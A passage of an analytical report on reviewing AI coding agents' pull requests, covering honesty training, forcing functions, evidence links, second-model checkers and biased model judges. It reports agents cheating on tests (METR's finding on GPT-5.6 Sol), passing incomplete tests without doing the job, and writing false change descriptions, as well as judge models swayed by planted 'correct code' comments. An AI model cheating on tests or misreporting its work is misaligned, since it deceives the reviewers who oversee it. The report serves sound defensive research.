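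### Training that pushes the other way

People who are less worried about approval training point out that developers can train models to pass tests instead. A persuasive explanation doesn't change whether a program passes. Wen and colleagues' comparison supports this view, since the model that had to pass every test misled students far less. Coding suits this approach better than most kinds of work because developers can run the output.

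The reply is weaker for properties that tests rarely cover, such as security, readability or whether the change solves the right problem, and reviewers are there largely to judge those. When the tests are incomplete, a model can also get the reward without doing the job, as in the two-test version.

Honesty training deals with the text more directly. OpenAI's method works because it uses impossible tasks, where the grader knows that any claim of success is false. In ordinary work, the grader has to check claims such as "preserves custom hook behavior", which is as hard for it as for a reviewer. If the grader often gets this wrong, the training again rewards claims that look honest. So the method should work best against falsehoods that the record can disprove, such as reporting a test that the agent never ran, and less well against errors that the model hasn't noticed.

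Models can also cheat on tests. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Its estimate of the model's ability therefore depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. METR published this finding even though OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, which makes it more credible. Cheating on a task is different from lying about it, because an agent that has found a way around a test can truthfully report that the test passed.

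## Ways to keep reviewers checking the code

Honesty training may make false claims rarer, but reviewers also need methods that still work when a description is wrong. Researchers and tool makers have proposed several, including temporarily hiding the description and having a second model check it. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from other kinds of decisions, developers' opinions, or tests on models alone. No study appears to have compared how many defects people find in agents' pull requests with and without any of them.

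### Judging the code before reading the explanation

People who expect explanations to persuade worry that a reviewer will read the description first and then read the code to confirm it. One answer is to show the description only after the reviewer has studied the diff and recorded a judgement. This is an example of a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick decision. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as aviation and medicine, where a doctor may have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

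*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that AI code review could require reviewers to name the failure they expect before seeing the test result, or to state which invariant (a condition that must always hold) they checked. Asking for an expected failure seems promising because people in the assertion experiment mostly looked for counterexamples only after something had made them suspicious.

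Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an experiment on steps of this kind with 199 people. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier work that withholding information, or making people commit to a judgement first, reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least when each decision stands alone. But it also cites a study in which 373 participants assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

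*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people often found the interventions that reduced overreliance most to be frustrating, complex or cumbersome. The cost-of-checking model gives a rough estimate of when forcing is worthwhile. If 5% of changes are flawed, each merged flaw wastes 20 hours, and the extra step takes six minutes, the step saves time overall only if it raises the share of flaws that reviewers catch by more than 10 percentage points. If only 1% of changes are flawed, it has to raise that share by more than 50 points, which is implausible. In a payment system where each merged flaw wastes 200 hours, an increase of more than 5 points would be enough even at 1%. Forcing therefore makes most sense for the few changes that could do serious damage.

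Hiding the description also hides the purpose of the change. A reviewer who sees the payment program lose its approval step can't tell whether somebody asked for that. Showing the issue or the prompt first, and the agent's description afterwards, would avoid most of this problem. Showing only part of the description may not work as well. In another experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of an AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and even less when they saw the whole solution.

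### Evidence attached to each claim

The maze experiments suggest another approach: leave the description where it is and make it quick to check. Each claim would come with something the reviewer can inspect or run. "Reject zero and negative amounts" could link to the new line and to a recorded run in which a payment of 0 caused an error. "All tests pass" could link to the output of the test command. AutoSD's explanations had this form, and the comparison with imagined results showed how much it matters that the runs are real.

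A log of test runs would show when an agent reports tests it never ran, but it wouldn't reveal a weak test or a mistake the agent repeated in its tests. It could also make a false claim look well supported, as would have happened with the cattrs agent's sentence if the log had included a run with a custom hook that happened to work.

Links from claims to lines of code also don't cover edits that the description leaves out. Links that start from the code could help. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* proposes breaking a change into *chunks*, each the smallest set of edits that can be merged together without breaking the build or the tests. The tool would link each chunk to the part of the prompt it serves and to the matching part of the model's reasoning. The payment diff has two chunks, one that refuses amounts of zero or less and one that removes the approval step. If the prompt asked only for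 the first, the second would have nothing to link to, and the reviewer would see an unexplained edit.

That depends on correct links, which a model would probably have to make. If the model tries to link every chunk to the prompt, it can always find a sentence that seems vaguely related. The reasoning is also doubtful evidence, since the study warns that a model's transcript of its own thinking may be confabulated.

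The evidence for this remedy is therefore mostly about its parts. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in large mazes, and AutoSD's logged experiments seem to have helped people judge small patches. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which people verified an AI's data analysis better when the tool split it into editable steps and assumptions. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers open the links in a long pull request, and unopened links could still reassure them.

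### Signals about where to look

An agent writes risky and safe lines in the same confident style, so a reviewer who takes this seriously has to read every line with equal care. On a long change, that reviewer usually ends up reading most of the code poorly. The developers in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, a June 2026 study in collaboration with the toolmaker JetBrains, saw this as the main problem and designed a review tool to address it.

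Seventeen practitioners wrote down what they found difficult about reviewing agents' changes across several files, then voted on groups of problems. The group about trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". Seven of the practitioners came back to sketch solutions with paper and craft materials. In the resulting workflow, reviewers see an overview of the change, then one file at a time, then individual chunks. The tool marks risky files and lines, and a second model, the "judge", shows red, yellow or green lights for possible bugs, factual errors and security problems.

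The researchers turned the sketches into a prototype with pre-written model output and showed survey respondents an animated demonstration. They received 97 responses and discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models. The remaining 43 people gave the three levels average scores between 3.50 and 3.91 out of 5, with the chunks scoring highest. Of the 43, 63% expected the tool to reduce their reviewing effort, and 63% agreed that it would help them make better merge decisions.

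The respondents gave opinions about a video and did not review a change with the tool, so the study can't show whether it would help people find defects. In addition, 35% of them had taken part in the earlier workshops. Of the 64 difficulties the developers listed, five concerned lack of trust and only two concerned trusting too much, which suggests that developers may overlook overreliance. People rarely notice the flaws they approved, so a tool that reviewers design for themselves may be better at saving effort than at preventing overreliance.

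Whether marking risky lines helps depends on how accurate the marks are and whether the reviewer also reads unmarked lines. Suppose a tool marks 200 lines of a 1,000-line change, and those lines contain 80% of the flaws. A reviewer with time for 400 lines would cover 40% of the flaws by reading at random, but 85% by reading the marked lines first and then 200 others. If the marks were no better than chance, that reviewer would still cover 40%, but one who stopped after the marked lines would cover only 20%.

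The proposed risk measure may not be very good. It marks a line as risky if people have rarely changed it, on the theory that such lines are more delicate. But people may change a line often because they keep getting it wrong, which would make it risky too. Misplaced marks would matter because reviewers tend to follow them, as the experiment with ChatGPT's reviews showed.

### A person's account of the purpose

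People who think explanations help are usually thinking of explanations of a change's purpose, which is the part a model is least able to supply. Some teams might therefore let agents describe the diff but require a person to explain why the change was made.

The Linux kernel already has a similar requirement. Zhang and colleagues note that its contributors must clearly describe both a change and the reason for it. For an agent's pull request, the easiest step is to attach the issue or the prompt. Some practitioners in the eye-tracking study compared the issue or prompt with the code.

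An explanation written by a person can also expose an omission. Suppose the payment change comes with the sentence "The bank charges us a fee for every request with an invalid amount." This explains the new check but not the missing approval step, so a reviewer who reads the whole diff has a reason to ask about that step.

There is little direct evidence. Developers say they value a statement of purpose, but the GitHub data on descriptions showed almost no relation between including one and getting the change merged, and merge rates are a weak indicator of defects.

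People also write poor explanations when they are busy. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of five active open-source projects in which about 44% of commit messages lacked sufficient detail, and another of more than 23,000 projects in which 14% were blank. For someone using an agent, the easiest way to satisfy the rule is to paste in a sentence the model wrote.

People can also write false explanations of their changes. In 2018, a commit to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, added a dependency with a backdoor for stealing the keys to Bitcoin wallets. The commit message described a routine update, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the backdoor went unnoticed for several months. Requiring a named person to explain a change makes someone accountable for it, but a reviewer still has to compare the explanation with the diff.

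### A second model to compare the text with the diff

Comparing a description with a diff is tedious for people, but a model can do it with little compute. A second model could therefore make the comparison, so the reviewer would only need to look at the mismatches it finds.

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how well models do this. They took real commits with good messages and had a language model rewrite the messages so that they no longer matched the code. Some rewrites named the wrong function, file or component. Others changed the operation (such as "add" to "remove") or the purpose, left out significant changes (understated scope), or described changes the commit didn't make (phantom changes).

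Six openly available models then judged whether each message matched its diff. On average they caught 86% of the false messages but also flagged 36% of the true ones. If 50 of 1,000 messages were false, a checker with these rates would flag 43 of them and about 340 of the 950 true ones, so only one flag in nine would be right. Precision on the benchmark was 80% because far more of its messages are false than one would expect in an ordinary project.

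The models were best at catching a wrong component, file path or operation, and worst at catching a false purpose. Prompting them to reason step by step reduced false alarms but made them miss more false messages. Showing them 20 extra lines of surrounding code helped the larger models but made the smaller ones less accurate. Current frontier models would probably do better on all of this, but no model can find a purpose that isn't in the diff.

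*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related checker that was tested on company data. It looks for unsupported statements in an automated reviewer's comments, not in authors' descriptions. In the paper's example, a change makes a program look up a user in the background instead of waiting for the answer, and the reviewer warns of an SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The diff doesn't touch any query, but the warning sounds sensible and a developer could waste time on it.

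HalluJudge has a model score a comment against the diff, from 0 (the diff supports every claim) to 4 (it supports none). The most elaborate of its four prompts has the model write a case that the comment fits the diff, then a case that it doesn't, then match each claim with specific lines and check whether the comment goes beyond the change. The researchers tested the prompts on 143 comments from pull requests at the software company Atlassian. Two human annotators, with a third settling disagreements, had judged 32 of the comments unsupported.

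With Google's Gemini 3, the elaborate prompt reached 0.85 for precision, recall and F1, which combines the two. The simplest prompt reached an F1 of 0.82. The headline price of $0.009 per comment is for the simplest prompt. The elaborate one cost about 50% more, but both prices are trivial next to the cost of a developer's time. The scores may slightly overstate the tool's accuracy. In one row of the results, the F1 is lower than the stated precision and recall could produce, which suggests that the figures average over supported and unsupported comments. A checker that passed every comment would have been right 78% of the time.

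The comparison with developers' reactions is weaker than the summary suggests. The researchers collected 557 comments that developers had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of the comments that HalluJudge labeled as supported, between 67% and 72% had a thumbs-up. But 66% of all 557 did, so HalluJudge's labels hardly predicted the developers' ratings. Part of the reason may be that developers dislike comments that are true but trivial, which HalluJudge isn't meant to catch. It would also have hidden at least 35% of the comments that developers liked.

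Teams already use models to review code that agents write. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified about 2.8 million agent pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one review from an AI product. In most of these (208,145), the same product had written and reviewed the code. A product may use different models for the two tasks, and the data don't show how many defects the reviews found. But if the same model does both, it may bring the same misunderstandings to the review.

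### Labels that sway a model's verdict

An automated reviewer that judges the code itself might also be open to persuasion. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this on 2,000 programs that people had written in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go for a programming contest. Half of the programs were correct. The researchers removed all the comments, asked six models whether each program was correct, and then asked again after adding text that didn't change what the program did.

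The simplest addition was the comment "correct code" at the top. These are the results for Python, with d' and c calculated from the published rates:

| Judge | Comment | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 79.7% | 36.5% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
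| Gemini 2.0 Flash | "Correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 64.2% | 19.3% | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Correct code" | 82.8% | 34.7% | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | None | 49.0% | 16.5% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | "Correct code" | 83.3% | 41.9% | 1.2 | −0.4 |

All four judge models became much more likely to accept programs, but their ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones barely changed. A comment that gave no reason had the same effect on these models as explanation A had on the hypothetical reviewer.

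Comments implying that an expert had written the code had a much smaller and less consistent effect. Comments suggesting that a beginner had written it, such as "I'm new to coding", made most judges stricter. Length also mattered. When the researchers put eight unused functions at the top of each program, Gemini accepted 53% of the wrong Python programs, up from 36.5%.

Judges rejected more programs, including correct ones, when the comments described the wrong task. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. A warning about a false comment might be useful to a reviewer, but a single verdict doesn't show whether the problem is in the comment or the code, which is a good reason to ask about each separately.

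Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict helped only a little. On wrong programs, the average shift that the additions caused fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but Gemini's accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

These models are old now, and a newer audit, *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), covers only two small open models and one GPT model from OpenAI. Each model acted as a judge, choosing between a right and a wrong answer to a programming task. The prompt included a flattering note about the first answer, for example that it was a refined version of the other or that its tone was more confident. The answers stayed the same.

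The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, picked the program favoured by the note about a confident tone about 92% of the time, whether or not that program was right. It chose correctly 92.6% of the time when the note favoured the right program and 8.4% of the time when it favoured the wrong one.

The GPT model was already much more accurate without notes, but the notes still affected its choices. Calling the right answer a refined version raised its accuracy on repairs from 82.9% to 92.5%. Attributing the right answer to a well-known model lowered its accuracy on choosing between unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%, so a flattering label doesn't always help. To save money, the researchers attached notes only to right answers when testing this model, so we don't know how it behaves when a label praises the wrong code. Being forced to choose between two programs is also different from deciding whether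 one pull request is good enough.

### Judges that reject correct code

Models that review code can also reject correct programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, from March 2026, gave five models more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked whether each program met the requirement. In one of the three test sets, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 58.5% when the prompt also asked it to explain any rejection, and 73.2% when the prompt asked for a corrected program as well. Over the same three prompts, the share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero.

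The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so writing them can't have influenced the verdict. More likely, a prompt that mentions faults a lot biases the model toward finding one. The effect varied between models: for Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrong rejections on the same test set rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, while for Mistral Small they fell when the prompt asked for an explanation and rose when it asked for a fix. In the study by Chen and colleagues, rejections of correct restaurant recommendations also rose with more text, but there the text was an account the judge had to read.

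In nearly half of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs, models claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In another 14.1%, they relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. A human reviewer who receives these reports has to check each one, and will probably stop checking after enough false alarms.

The researchers propose a filter for cases where a model rejects a program and offers a corrected version. The filter runs both programs on the same tests, and if they behave identically, the rejection has little to support it. This makes the model's criticism checkable, much as a logged run does for an author's claim. Both methods work only if the tests cover the behaviour in dispute.

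### Hiding the description from the checker

An automated reviewer that never sees the pull request's description can't be swayed by it or pick up its mistakes, such as a false claim that custom hooks still work. This is like asking human reviewers to judge the code before they read the description, but it is easier to enforce, since people may get annoyed by the rule or read the description early.

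Comments in the code can still persuade a reviewer after the description is removed. The comments that swayed the judges in Moon and colleagues' study were inside the code, so a tool would have to strip those out too, but some comments carry information that a reviewer needs. A checker that uses the same model as the author may also make the author's mistake independently.

Losing the purpose of the change is more serious. Given only the payment diff, a checker can report that large payments no longer need approval, but it can't tell whether that is a bug or the purpose of the change. It can either flag every removal, which gives the reviewer many false alarms, or guess what the author wanted. In their wrong rejections, the models invented requirements even when the task was written down, which suggests that they guess badly.

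A checker could learn what a change is for from the issue or the original prompt, which contain no claims about the finished code. It could receive that text with the diff, run the code and list what it finds. The test that exposed the cattrs bug would have given the same result whether or not the reviewing model had seen the author's sentence. A separate step could then check the agent's description against the diff. When the issue is a single vague line, as many are, the checker has to guess the purpose, and a person who knows what the change is for has to read the diff.
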